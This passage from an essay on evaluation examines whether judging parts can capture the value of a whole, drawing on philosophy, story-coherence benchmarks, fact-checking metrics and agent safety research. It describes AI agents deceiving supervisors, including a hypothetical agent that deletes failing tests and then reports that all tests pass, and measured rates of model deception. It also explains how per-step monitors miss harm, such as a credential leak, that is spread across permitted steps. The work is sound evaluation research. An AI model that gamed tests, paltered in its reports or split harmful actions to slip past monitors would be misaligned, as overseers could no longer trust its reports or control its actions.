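The dispute affects how judges could share the work, though it may not affect the total. If Moore is right, one judge can score the painting once and for all, another can score the awareness, and only the extra 8 requires someone who considers both together. If Dancy is right, nobody can score the painting without knowing whether anyone is looking at it. In the assessment of AI outputs, a rubric with a separate criterion for how well the sections build on one another follows Moore's pattern, while a judge who reads the complete answer before scoring each sentence follows Dancy's.

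Some philosophers doubt that there are any organic unities. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* questions the principle and discusses Moore's method of isolation, in which one imagines a thing existing alone. It is hard to say what consciousness of nothing in particular would be worth. *A Defense of Organic Unities* (2015) takes Moore's side and replies to the objection that the parts change their value.

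### The additive fallacy

A judge who wants to know what one part contributes can compare two cases that differ only in that part. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, examined how moral philosophers use such comparisons, which he calls contrast arguments. They run as follows:

1. Two cases are alike in every respect except for one factor, such as whether someone kills a person or lets that person die.
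2. One case is morally worse than the other, so the factor makes a difference here. (Or the two are equally bad, so it makes none.)
3. A factor that makes a difference anywhere makes a difference everywhere.
4. Therefore the factor matters in general. (Or it never matters.)

The best-known pair comes from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. Jones goes to the bathroom with the same plan, sees his cousin slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels judged that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. His opponents rely on the third premise as he does, but they conclude the opposite from other pairs in which killing does seem worse.

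Kagan objects to that premise, which he calls the ubiquity thesis. It would follow if the moral status of an act were a sum to which each factor contributed separately. If the status is V = f(x) + g(rest), where x is the factor in question, then changing x from 0 to 1 changes V by f(1) − f(0) whatever the rest of the case is like. But people who use contrast arguments seldom defend the assumption that factors combine by addition, and without it we can't draw conclusions about one pair of cases from another.

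Self-defence shows how the premise can fail. Suppose that the wrongness of an act is

(6 + 4d)(1 − s),

where d is 1 for killing and 0 for letting die, and s is 1 if the person who dies is a murderous attacker whom the agent can stop in no other way, and 0 otherwise. Letting an innocent person die then has a wrongness of 6 and killing one has a wrongness of 10. With the attacker, both figures are 0. Someone who considers only innocent people finds a difference of 4, and someone who considers only attackers finds none. Neither has made a mistake about the cases. The error comes in extending the result to all the others.

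Someone setting the weights in a rubric can easily make the same inference. A developer might add a safety warning to one answer, see its rating rise by ten points, and then give ten points for warnings in every answer. The inference is safe if the criteria are additively independent, as defined in the previous section, but a single pair of answers can't show that they are.

### Redescribing the parts

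Someone who thinks value is additive can reply that these examples list the wrong parts. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, holds that a thing's overall value is always the sum of the values of its features, though he grants that this view seems unpopular in ethics and economics. He begins by assuming that some features are the ultimate bearers of value. For personal desire, these are whatever the person wants for its own sake, such as freedom from pain.

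If the ultimate bearers can include relations, we can count "killing an innocent person" and "killing an attacker in self-defence" as features, rather than counting "killing" and "the victim is an attacker" separately. The first has a wrongness of 10 wherever it occurs and the second a wrongness of 0, so contributions add up again. Similarly, "looking at a second painting just like the first" can have a lower value than "looking at a painting", which puts Chisholm's combinations in the right order.

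The reply always works arithmetically, since in the extreme case the whole can count as a single feature. But because it holds for every possible pattern of values, a judge can't use it to tell which outputs can safely be evaluated part by part.

Including a passage's relations in its description also requires the judge to know more about the rest of the work. Suppose the butler in a detective story enters the library in chapter nine. The passage may be perfectly good on its own. Redescribed to include its relations, it might be "the butler enters the library, although he was in Vienna that night", which has a fixed negative value that one can add to the others. But only a judge who remembers from chapter two that the butler was in Vienna can tell that this description fits chapter nine. The judge therefore has to work out the relations between parts when describing them, rather than leaving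 this to the aggregation rule.

This is sometimes worthwhile. If the judge knows in advance that chapter nine depends only on chapter two, the judge need only read those two together, as with the overlapping groups of attributes in the previous section. But a judge often has to read a whole story to find out which passages depend on which.

### Lives with equal moments

Philosophers have debated the same question about lives instead of stories. The simplest view, as Heathwood puts it, is that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its days. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that a good life is not "just a string of good years".

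Velleman imagines two lives. One begins with hardship, and hard work then leads to success and satisfaction. The other begins with privilege and success and slides into deprivation. The good years are equally good in both lives and the bad years equally bad, so the totals match. He expects most people to prefer the first life. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, uses the term "shape of a life hypothesis" for the idea that a life is better if well-being rises over its course than if it falls.

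This first comparison does not rule out a weighted sum. One that counts later years more heavily would favour the life that improves, and it needs only the yearly scores in order. The plain sum could therefore be the wrong rule for combining those scores.

Velleman's second comparison is harder to accommodate. Both lives contain ten years of marital strife followed by contentment. In one, the person regards the strife as a dead loss, and in the other, as the foundation of the later happiness. "The bad times are just as bad in both lives", he writes in a passage quoted in course notes from MIT, but in the second life the later years redeem them. The good and bad years come in the same order in both lives, so giving later years more weight cannot distinguish the lives. If Velleman is right that they differ in value, the yearly scores leave out information that any rule would need to tell them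 apart.

They have lost the meaning of the events. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) proposes that two events stand in a narrative relation if the second can affect the significance of the first. The later event then limits how one can truthfully evaluate the earlier one and which feelings about it are appropriate.

A chapter that shares Velleman's title, *Well-Being and Time*, defends summing. On this view, the value of a life is the good in it minus the bad, every period has equal weight, and narrative counts only where it affects the person's experience. This suggests an answer to the marriage example. Somebody who thinks of the ten years as wasted presumably feels regret, while somebody who thinks of them as a foundation presumably feels some satisfaction. These feelings occur in the later years, so those years are not equally good, and the sum already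 includes the difference. Velleman stipulates that the moments are equally good, but a defender of summing can reply that people do not keep to the stipulation when they imagine the two lives, and that their preference shows only that they have imagined one as happier. More examples of the same kind seem unlikely to settle this.

*A new well-being atomism* holds instead that the value of a life depends solely on the value of each moment, and that such a theory can still capture the features critics say it misses. One could also let later events change how good an earlier moment was for the person. This keeps the sum but gives up the fixed values, as Dancy does. But then nobody can say during the tenth year of the marriage how good that year is, because that depends on what happens in later years.

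Written stories make the problem easier to study because two versions of a story can contain exactly the same sentences, whereas nobody can check that two lives contain equal moments.

### How a story can fail between its passages

Narrative coherence is a relation among the passages of a story. In a coherent story, causes come before their effects, a fact established in one passage stays true until something changes it, and the ending resolves questions from the beginning. Unlike vividness or clumsiness, coherence in this sense can't belong to a single passage.

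Suppose that a story contains these three sentences, many pages apart:

> The ferry was the only way to reach the island.

> From December to March, the ferry did not run.

> One January morning Anna, who had spent Christmas on the mainland, walked up from the island's harbour to the church.

Each sentence is fine on its own, and so is each pair, because Anna could have taken the ferry if it ran in January, or another boat if there was one. Only the three together are impossible. A judge who scores every sentence finds no fault, and neither does a judge who compares every pair. Comparing larger sets soon takes much more work, because a story of 200 sentences has 19,900 pairs but 1,313,400 sets of three.

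Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, give a definition that covers such cases. Let F be the set of statements that are true in the story. A statement φ in F is a *continuity error* if the other statements, taken together, imply that φ is false:

F without φ ⟹ not φ.

A fuller version of the definition adds the reader's common knowledge to the other statements. By this definition, all three sentences about the island are continuity errors, since any two of them imply that the third is false. There is no fact about which sentence is the wrong one, but a judge who scores sentences one at a time has to deduct the point from one of them. Benchmarks usually treat whatever comes first as correct.

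Judging statements in isolation can also suggest contradictions that are not there. Sclar and colleagues describe a tale in which a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. The sleep and the chase seem incompatible without the waking. When Claude 3.5 Haiku summarised the tale, it left out the waking, so the summary has the dragon chasing the prince while asleep. Both remaining statements are faithful to the original, so each would pass a check against it.

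### Summarising a book from its summaries

OpenAI had met such problems in an early attempt to judge long texts in parts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although the models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut the book into short sections, and the model summarised each section, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a single summary of the book.

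Human workers supplied the feedback for training. They compared each summary only with the text the model had just received, which at the higher levels was itself a string of summaries, so they did not have to read the book. The team estimated that collecting data from people who had read it would have cost over 50 times as much per item.

For the final test, two workers read each of 40 popular new books in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for slightly more than 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, but on average people wrote much better ones. The ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any of the separate tasks that led up to them, which the team attributed to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

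Better local work would reduce accumulated errors, but some of the failures that the team describes can occur even when each local judgment is reasonable. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and described the request as a marriage proposal. A worker comparing the summary with that passage could reasonably have approved it. The team also points to small signs of love or resentment scattered through a novel. Each is too minor to belong in its chapter's summary, but leaving them all out means the summary of the whole novel lacks one of the book's main themes.

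The summaries often read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir, by a model trained only to imitate human examples, moves from Obama's thoughts on how brutal politics will be to a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, then to American policy in the Middle East. The model received summaries of earlier sections but nothing from later ones, so it had no information about which details would turn out to matter. Newer models can process a whole novel at once, which removes the original reason for summarizing section by section, though they can still miss things in it.

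### Finding planted plot holes

Sclar and colleagues tested whether models could detect continuity errors by inserting them into coherent stories. Their program picked a fact from the first act of a short story and had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false. It then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. The opening and the remainder each come from a consistent story, so the error arises from combining them. Human checkers confirmed a genuine plot hole in 207 of about 300 results. The test mixes these with 207 unaltered stories, and the average length is 731 words.

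Nine English students classified 76% of a sample correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, also scored 76% on the test. A program that examined pairs of sentences in isolation scored 53%, against 50% for guessing, and almost never located the contradiction. It tended to wrongly flag sentences that the rest of the story reconciles. This is some evidence against checking sentences in pairs, but the program also used a much smaller language model than the leading systems, which may explain part of the gap.

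Models also made mistakes when they read the whole story. On 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words, the best model, OpenAI's o1, classified only 61% correctly. o3-mini did worse on these tales when it was allowed to reason for longer. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors would probably do better.

Sclar and colleagues then ran their best detector on stories written by models. It flagged continuity errors in 31% of the original fairy tales and in 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, the best-performing model. The detector misjudges about one story in four, so the increase is more informative than either percentage.

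### Contradictions in longer stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on stories they write themselves. Most of its 2,000 prompts lead to stories of several thousand words. An AI checker searches each story for 19 types of inconsistency and must quote both the original fact and the passage that contradicts it. GPT-5 with reasoning did best, at 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, while the weakest model made 3.7. Mistakes about facts and about time were the most common.

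The distance between the two quotations shows how much text a judge would have to read together. The average gap was 31% of the story's length for contradictions about geography and 30% for contradictions about dates and times. In a 9,000-word story that is around 2,700 words, so a judge reading it in 1,000-word sections would usually see the two passages separately. Confusions of narrative perspective had an average gap of only 5%, so a judge reading one section at a time could catch many of them.

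To test the checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. It found 55% of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. On F1, a measure that combines these two percentages, the checker scored 0.68 and two professional web novelists scored 0.28. However, the novelists earned a dollar per story and completed all 200 in two days, so they can't have done much close reading. The checker also treats every contradiction as a fault. A surprise ending may contradict what came before on purpose, and readers can judge whether it succeeds only from the completed story.

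Much longer stories are harder to judge as well as to write. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, studied stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. When an AI judge read an entire story and listed its contradictions, the number per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by a similar amount again at 100,000. The number fell because the judge listed a smaller share of the errors in longer stories, not because the writing had improved.

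Their remedy is to give the judge the complete story but have it report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages falls in roughly the last 10,000 words. Each judgment covers only part of the story but can use all of it as evidence. In a separate test with planted errors, the judge was no worse at catching explicit contradictions when up to 100,000 words came before them.

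Wan and Chen used this method to compare two ways of writing a long story chapter by chapter. In one, the model rewrote a summary of the plot after each chapter and had only that summary and the outline to go by. In the other, it kept structured records of the characters, past events and unresolved promises, and could also search and reread earlier chapters. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the writer, the first method produced 9.2 contradictions per 10,000 words in stories of 10,000 words and 11.8 in stories of 100,000. The second produced 6.4 and 7.2. Taking away the records raised the number of errors, and taking away the ability to look back raised it more, especially for factual details and timelines. A summary can omit the exact detail that a later chapter needs, as it did in OpenAI's experiment. (These error rates are far higher than those of Li and colleagues mainly because a different judge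 did the counting, so one cannot compare the two sets.)

A judge who stops reading early can also miss contradictions. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) followed stories in simulated worlds for 20 steps and recorded when each first contradicted itself. Stopping at step 10 would have missed 37% of these first contradictions in one group of models and 56% in another.

### Whether a judge of the whole notices

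A judge with access to every passage may still give an incoherent story a good mark. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) had language models rate matched pairs of coherent and incoherent stories. The models' internal states contained information about which stories were incoherent, but their ratings hardly reflected it. No model's average quality ratings for the two versions differed by more than one point. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also found that AI judges have great difficulty evaluating stories and other kinds of long text.

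Human readers don't always let good style make up for poor logic. One annotator in *POLARIS* (2026), a project to train small models to write long stories, remarked that "the good writing doesn't save the logical incoherence" of a story. A weighted sum of style and logic scores would let a high score for style offset a low one for logic.

For published novels, however, adding up judgments of the parts has done better than a single reading. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected 600 recent novels averaging 121,000 tokens and compared AI judges' scores for 150 of them with readers' ratings on Goodreads. When GPT-4o scored each chapter and a program averaged the results, the rank correlation with readers was 0.15, which means that about 58% of pairs of books were in the same order as in the readers' ratings. When GPT-4o read a whole book in one pass,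 which Yang and Jin could test only on the shorter books, the correlation was 0.06, or about 53% of pairs.

When GPT-4o scored a chapter, it also received a summary of the plot up to that point, so it could notice a contradiction with an earlier chapter if the summary mentioned the relevant fact. Goodreads ratings do not measure coherence specifically. Yang and Jin found that they depend heavily on enjoyment and emotional impact, and readers may love a book despite its plot holes.

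## Misleading accounts made of true statements

A factual account can leave readers with a false belief even when everything in it is true. Unlike a story with a plot hole, it contains no contradiction for readers to find. In January 1998, the interviewer Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky, and Clinton answered, "There is not a sexual relationship". Many viewers concluded that there had never been one. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) point out that the answer was accurate because it was in the present tense and the relationship had ended months earlier.

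Someone judging such an account can ask whether each statement is true or whether the account gives its reader an accurate belief. The answers can differ because readers infer connections that the text does not state. Those inferences depend on what readers already know. For example, a viewer who knew the dates would have noticed Clinton's choice of tense. Someone judging the account by the belief it produces therefore needs to have a particular reader in mind, usually one who knows nothing else about the subject.

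### Omission, order and paltering

The simplest way to mislead with true statements is to leave something out. A biography might report that its subject stood trial for fraud but omit his acquittal. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news articles into eight types, including omitted comparative data, possible consequences and questions of responsibility.

The order of true statements can mislead too. Readers tend to assume that a text describes events in the order they happened, and that an earlier event helped to cause a later one. If a hospital report mentions a new drug before a rash, they may therefore conclude that the drug helped to cause the rash.

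*Paltering* is the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. In an example from Rogers and colleagues, a company's sales have grown for ten years, but its negotiator expects them to be flat next year. If the other party asks about next year, the negotiator could lie by predicting growth, or palter by replying that sales have grown consistently over the last ten years. If the other party instead remarks that sales will surely keep rising, and the negotiator doesn't correct them, that is a lie by omission.

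Paltering requires an intention to mislead, but an AI system can create the same false impression by accident. The person who relies on its answer is misled either way, so an evaluator concerned with accuracy does not need to establish what the system intended.

### True answers in a negotiation

Rogers and colleagues measured how paltering affects beliefs in a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students each played the owner of a piece of land, worth $36–44 million for housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyers worked for the experimenters and always planned to develop the land commercially. When a seller asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer either admitted they were commercial, claimed to be planning housing, or paltered. The palter began with a true statement: "We have only ever developed residential property before."

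| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Honesty rating after learning the plan (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

No difference between the palter and the lie was statistically significant. Until sellers learned the truth, they trusted buyers who had paltered about as much as honest ones. A fact-checker who scored only the truth of the buyers' statements would have grouped the palter with the honest answer, although it affected sellers much as the lie did.

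Francesca Gino, one of the experiment's co-authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where the authors report who collected the data, three of her four co-authors say she took no part in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth does not know.

Language models palter as well, and training on human feedback can make their paltering more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) estimated how much four misleading habits of an AI assistant reduced the value of the decisions people made after using it. The estimated loss from paltering rose from 0.49 before this training to 0.89 after it, which made paltering the most harmful of the four. People who rate an answer without knowing the facts presumably cannot tell that it has misled them.

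### Checking claims one at a time

The usual way to check a long text for accuracy comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They studied biographies written by language models, and chose to split them into claims because a single sentence often mixes truth and error. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did so. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the text into *atomic facts*, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information.
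2. Check each one against a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and score it 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not.
3. Report the share that the source supports.

For a text with n claims, the score is

(s1 + s2 + ... + sn) / n.

ChatGPT's biographies scored 58% on average. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, but an automated version came within two percentage points of the human result. Many later evaluators follow the same procedure.

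The formula treats accuracy as additive. In a biography with 35 claims, each supported claim contributes 1/35, whatever the other 34 are. Min and colleagues state that they weight every claim equally. A developer who thinks a false accusation of murder matters more than a wrong birthday can change the weights, but that does not help if the claims are all true and mislead only in combination.

The formula also does not account for omissions, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. If every claim in the biography of the man tried for fraud is true, the biography scores 100% whether or not it mentions his acquittal.

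The score also depends on how one splits the text. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and obtained different FActScores. One method produced an average of 20 claims per biography that were faithful to the original sentences, and another produced 42. Smaller claims make it easier to locate an error, but they leave more of the connections between claims unchecked.

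### Two people in one biography

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that models readily produce false biographies out of true claims. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936, which is true of the swimmer, and died in 1970, which is true of the football figure. No such person existed, but the biography's FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

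To see how often models mix up people who share a name, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by several people (4.6 on average). They gave models Wikipedia passages about the people with each name and asked for a biography. Four open models, including two versions of Llama, tended to mix people up, while ChatGPT handled the names much better. Chiang and Lee trace the evaluators' failure to the assumption that any combination of true claims is true.

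Their version of the score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that an uninformed reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks every claim in the group against only that person's Wikipedia page. If the best match for Hanley is the swimmer, the date of death counts as unsupported. When people applied this method by hand to biographies by two of the open models, the scores were 8% to 16% lower than the ordinary FActScores.

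The same true claims can pass or fail under this method, depending on the text around them. One model wrote a paragraph about two men called Joseph F. Smith, a church president and a politician, but made clear that they were different people. The paragraph scored 87% under both methods. The method still scores each claim separately and averages the scores, so the aggregation rule has not changed. The improvement comes from reading the whole paragraph before checking its claims, much as Dancy would have a judge look at a thing's context before valuing it.

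### True events in a misleading order

MontageLie, the collection of rearranged accounts by Zheng and colleagues, tests whether evaluators notice when the order of events falsely implies a cause. It contains 1,303 source texts from books and television transcripts, each with an accurate summary. A model rewrote every summary so that the same events appeared to happen in a different order. In one example, Mike was violent towards Amy, who left him and later went out with John. In the misleading version, she goes out with John first, and this seems to provoke the violence.

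People who checked a sample of 200 misleading accounts agreed that nearly all of them changed the meaning without changing the events. So if the claim-by-claim checks are correct, every claim in both the accurate summary and the misleading account scores 1.

Zheng and colleagues report their results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUC is the probability that the evaluator gives a randomly chosen accurate summary a higher score than a randomly chosen misleading account, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 100% means that every accurate summary scores higher than every misleading account, while an evaluator that scores at random, or gives every text the same score, gets 50%.

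With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, FActScore had an AUC of 50.5%, almost exactly chance. The same model reached 64.2% when it compared the complete account with the complete source and gave a single rating. Three other evaluators that check whole sentences instead of atomic facts scored between 51.6% and 56.6%.

The FActScore result is a clear case of lost information, so replacing the average with another rule would not help. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the whole text, had the information it needed but often failed to use it. Its AUC was 69% for the most heavily rearranged accounts and 59% for those closest to the original. It had the highest average of the thirteen evaluators that compared complete texts, but it is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

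These errors don't seem to come from confusing the order in which events are told with the order in which they happened. A flashback puts an earlier event later in the text without misleading readers. When Zheng and colleagues retold the accurate summaries with flashbacks and similar devices, the evaluators' scores hardly changed.

### Adding order to the checks

Zheng and colleagues then built an evaluator, DoveScore, that adds a check of the order. It separates claims about events from descriptions that do not depend on time, such as "octopuses have three hearts", and checks each claim against the source. A model next lists the supported events twice, once in the order given by the source and once in the order given by the account. The order score is

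1 − (pairs of events in reversed order / all pairs of events),

and the total is

α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported),

where α is the proportion of claims that concern events.

In the misleading hospital report, the nurse gives the drug, the patient develops a rash, and the nurse calls the doctor. In fact, the nurse gave the drug last, so the report reverses two of the three pairs of events (drug and rash, drug and call). The order score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. All the claims are true and all concern events, so the total is also 0.33. The accurate report scores 1, but FActScore would give both reports 1.

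DoveScore reached an AUC of 65.3% on MontageLie, almost 15 points more than FActScore with the same model. This recovers much of the performance lost by checking claims separately, but it is only a point better than asking the model to judge the whole text. DoveScore still relies on a model to work out the order of events, and the model makes mistakes.

Even a perfect count of reversed pairs would not measure how serious each reversal is. If a report says that the patient developed a rash, the nurse gave the drug, and the nurse then called the doctor, one pair is reversed and the order score is 0.67. A report that says the nurse called the doctor before the rash appeared, and then gave the drug, also has one reversed pair and gets the same score. But the first report implies that the nurse gave a drug without first consulting the doctor, which is a much more serious accusation.

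### Newer evaluators

Several later evaluators keep more context with each claim or weigh the evidence more carefully. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) attaches details of time, place and cause to a claim, so that "France has a population of 64.5 million" keeps its date and the note that it excludes overseas departments. This helps when a text states a cause outright, but when the text only implies a cause, the evaluator has no words to extract.

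TriQua reports the share of claims and attached details that the evidence supports. Across five models, its scores for ChatGPT's biographies correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91. But the human scores were also shares of supported claims, so this comparison could not show whether either kind of score misses a misleading combination of true claims.

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability that each claim is true from its relation to several pieces of evidence and from the relations among those pieces. In one example, a claim has a probability of 0.32 when a source conflicts with it. Adding a second source that contradicts the first raises the probability to 0.59. The method then counts the claims that are more likely true than false. It does not link claims to one another, so both of Dick Hanley's dates would presumably pass.

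To detect a misleading omission, an evaluator has to look outside the text. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a misinformation detector that writes out the fact an article seems to have omitted and uses it when reasoning about the article. Finding what is missing is difficult, though. In *RCMN* (2026), models that saw only a message's claim and some context could often infer how readers would interpret the message, but were considerably less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on an omission.

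### What models conclude from true statements

True statements can also mislead AI systems. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models questions they could answer correctly unaided, each with a true statement that did not apply to the question. The statements led the models to a particular wrong answer 29% of the time on average. One older model, OLMo-2-13B, raised the average with a rate of 73%, while the other five ranged from 16% to 26%. False statements that did apply misled the models 75% of the time.

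*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on collections of true posts about real news events. Each collection suggested a rumour that no single post established. After the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, for instance, posts placed a police officer at the scene early on and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, which the posts did not show. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of such rumours.

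Adding more judges did not solve the problem. When five copies of a model voted, the majority accepted between 60% and 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another AI judge read all the original posts along with the five reports, which confidently explained the same unsupported conclusion. It still accepted between 58% and 70% of the rumours.

Hu and colleagues also looked for the post that contributed most to a model's acceptance of each rumour. Deleting that post reversed the model's acceptance in 15.5% of collections, compared with 4.8% for deleting a random post. But adding it to ordinary reports about the event had no consistent effect on acceptance. The influence of a true statement therefore depended on the statements around it, as one would expect if they interact.

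One remedy is to check the conclusion as well as the statements. A monitor for rumours raises an alarm when many posts make a claim plausible but none establishes it. Giving the monitor's assessment to four models made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. However, the monitor looks for a single post that establishes the claim, so it can also raise an alarm about a sound claim that takes two posts together to establish. It found a single establishing post for only 39% of the claims that were not rumours.

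### Deception spread over several messages

An agent that works for days may send its supervisor many short reports. They deceive across steps if each is defensible when the agent sends it, but together they leave the supervisor with a false belief. Suppose an agent has to repair a program until it passes a suite of 200 tests, and reports on three successive days:

> The suite has 200 tests, and 120 have passed so far.

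> I have dealt with the tests that were holding up the work.

> Every test in the suite now passes.

The supervisor concludes that the program passes all 200 tests, but on the second day the agent deleted 30 tests that the program kept failing. The program passes the 170 that remain. A judge who compares each day's report with that day's files can find all three reports true, though the second is vague.

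An agent that had repaired the program properly could have sent the same three reports. The local scores would be 1, 1, 1 for both agents, so no aggregation rule could distinguish the honest agent from the other. A judge could tell them apart by checking whether the suite in the third report contains the same tests as the suite in the first, which requires records from two different days.

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated long projects to see how often such patterns occur. An AI agent worked through 14 connected tasks for a start-up company, from estimating the market to planning a launch, while an AI supervisor gave feedback. Unexpected events, such as lost data or an investor's deadline, put the agent under pressure. Afterwards an AI auditor read the whole history and marked each exchange as deceptive or not. Across 11 models, the share it marked as deceptive ranged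 from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3.

Most of this was outright fabrication, which a check of individual statements could catch if the checker had the facts. The simulation's high rates are therefore weaker evidence about true but misleading reports than they might seem. The supervisors also tended to trust the more deceptive models less, whereas the sellers in the land negotiation had trusted the palterers as much as anyone else.

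Xu and colleagues compared two ways of auditing the same work. An auditor with access to the history found 7.1% more deceptive exchanges than one that saw only the step right after each unexpected event. Up to 12.6% of the additional cases involved subtle omissions or misstatements several turns after the event. The auditor with the history also examined more steps, which may explain some of the gain.

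One of their examples does require a comparison between steps. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give the round number whenever it cited a document. The model eventually replied that it had "internalized the requirements", but it kept citing documents incorrectly. An auditor who read only that reply would have had no reason to doubt it.

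## Harm that no single step contains

An agent's actions can each be acceptable and still together leak a password, empty a bank account or destroy a database, much as acceptable sentences can together make a misleading report. *Harm in combination* is harm from a trajectory whose steps would each have been harmless without the others. It has three main forms.

Two harmless acts can have a harmful *joint effect*, whichever comes first. Suppose only two nurses on a ward can run its dialysis machine, and an AI scheduler gives both the same day off. Either day off would have been fine without the other.

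Small contributions can together cross a threshold. An agent that buys office supplies might overdraw the company's account by making 200 purchases, each of which the company could easily afford on its own.

The same acts can also be harmful in one order and harmless in another. An agent that copies a database to a new server and then deletes the original has moved the database, but if it deletes the original first, it has nothing left to copy.

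The local scores sometimes contain enough information to detect this kind of harm. If a judge records the price of each of an agent's 200 purchases, a rule can add up the prices and compare the total with the account balance. But if the judge records only that each purchase was affordable, all 200 scores are passes whether or not the agent has overdrawn the account.

### A leak made of permitted steps

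*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives an example in which the order of steps matters. An agent is allowed to read an internal file and to send email. It causes a leak if it reads a file containing credentials, such as passwords, and then emails the contents to someone outside the company, but not if it sends the email before opening the file.

A judge who sees only one step at a time cannot deal with such cases properly. To prove this, take a judge who accepts or rejects each step on sight, and who accepts a trajectory if and only if every step is acceptable. Now consider two trajectories that a company would want to allow:

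- **Repair:** the agent copies the passwords into its working file, then logs in to a server.
- **Update:** the agent writes a summary of customer feedback in its working file, then emails the working file to a client.

A judge who allows both the repair and the update has accepted all four steps. But an agent can also copy the passwords into its working file and then email that file to a client. The judge has already accepted each of these steps and cannot see what came before the email, so the judge must accept the leak. The judge can prevent it only by rejecting the copying, which also stops the repair, or the email, which also stops the update.

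In general, a judge who evaluates each step alone and accepts every step of two trajectories must also accept any trajectory assembled from those steps. This holds even if the steps are reordered or repeated, so the proof covers all three forms of combined harm. A more intelligent judge has the same limit. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rules that check each tool call alone also have this limit when somebody deliberately splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

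The proof assumes that the email step looks the same in both trajectories. If the judge could read the attached file and saw a password in it, that step alone would reveal the leak. The proof also assumes that the judge only accepts or rejects. A judge who labelled one step "handles passwords" and the other "sends a file outside the company" would give an aggregation rule more information, though the rule would still need a way to check whether the passwords were in the file.

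### A judge who can see the history

Dhodapkar and Pishori draw the stronger conclusion that judging steps independently "fundamentally cannot" detect this kind of harm, because such a judge lacks the context of the trajectory. This is true of a judge without context, but a judge can check steps one by one and still have the context if it receives everything the agent has done so far along with the next proposed action. When the agent proposes to email the working file, this judge can refuse if the file contains passwords and allow the email if the file contains a summary of customer feedback.

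A judge given the earlier actions can prevent all three forms of harm by rejecting a proposed action a_t exactly when the sequence a_1, ..., a_t would be harmful. Every harmful trajectory has a first step at which it becomes harmful, and this judge stops the agent at that step and not before. If harm becomes unavoidable before it happens, as when a lorry is already too close to a wall to brake, the judge can count the sequence as harmful once it makes the harm unavoidable. A judge given only the current step therefore fails because it lacks context, not because it gives its verdicts one step at a time.

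Such a judge needs a complete record, which may have to include other agents' actions, and must be able to check an action before the agent carries it out. *G-CARB* (2026) describes such a system for agents that run on small language models. In its example, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later tries to email the note to an outsider. A lightweight program tracks where information came from, so it can connect the proposed email with the earlier reading. It then blocks or allows the email without consulting another language model.

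*SciTrace* (2026) tested a check of this sort on agents that do scientific research. The check considered the trajectory, and it caught 78.8% of the runs in which a monitor had approved every tool call but GPT-4o judged the whole trajectory unsafe. The monitor missed all of these runs by definition, so the figure measures what the extra check added and does not show which method catches more harm overall.

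### Predicting a violation

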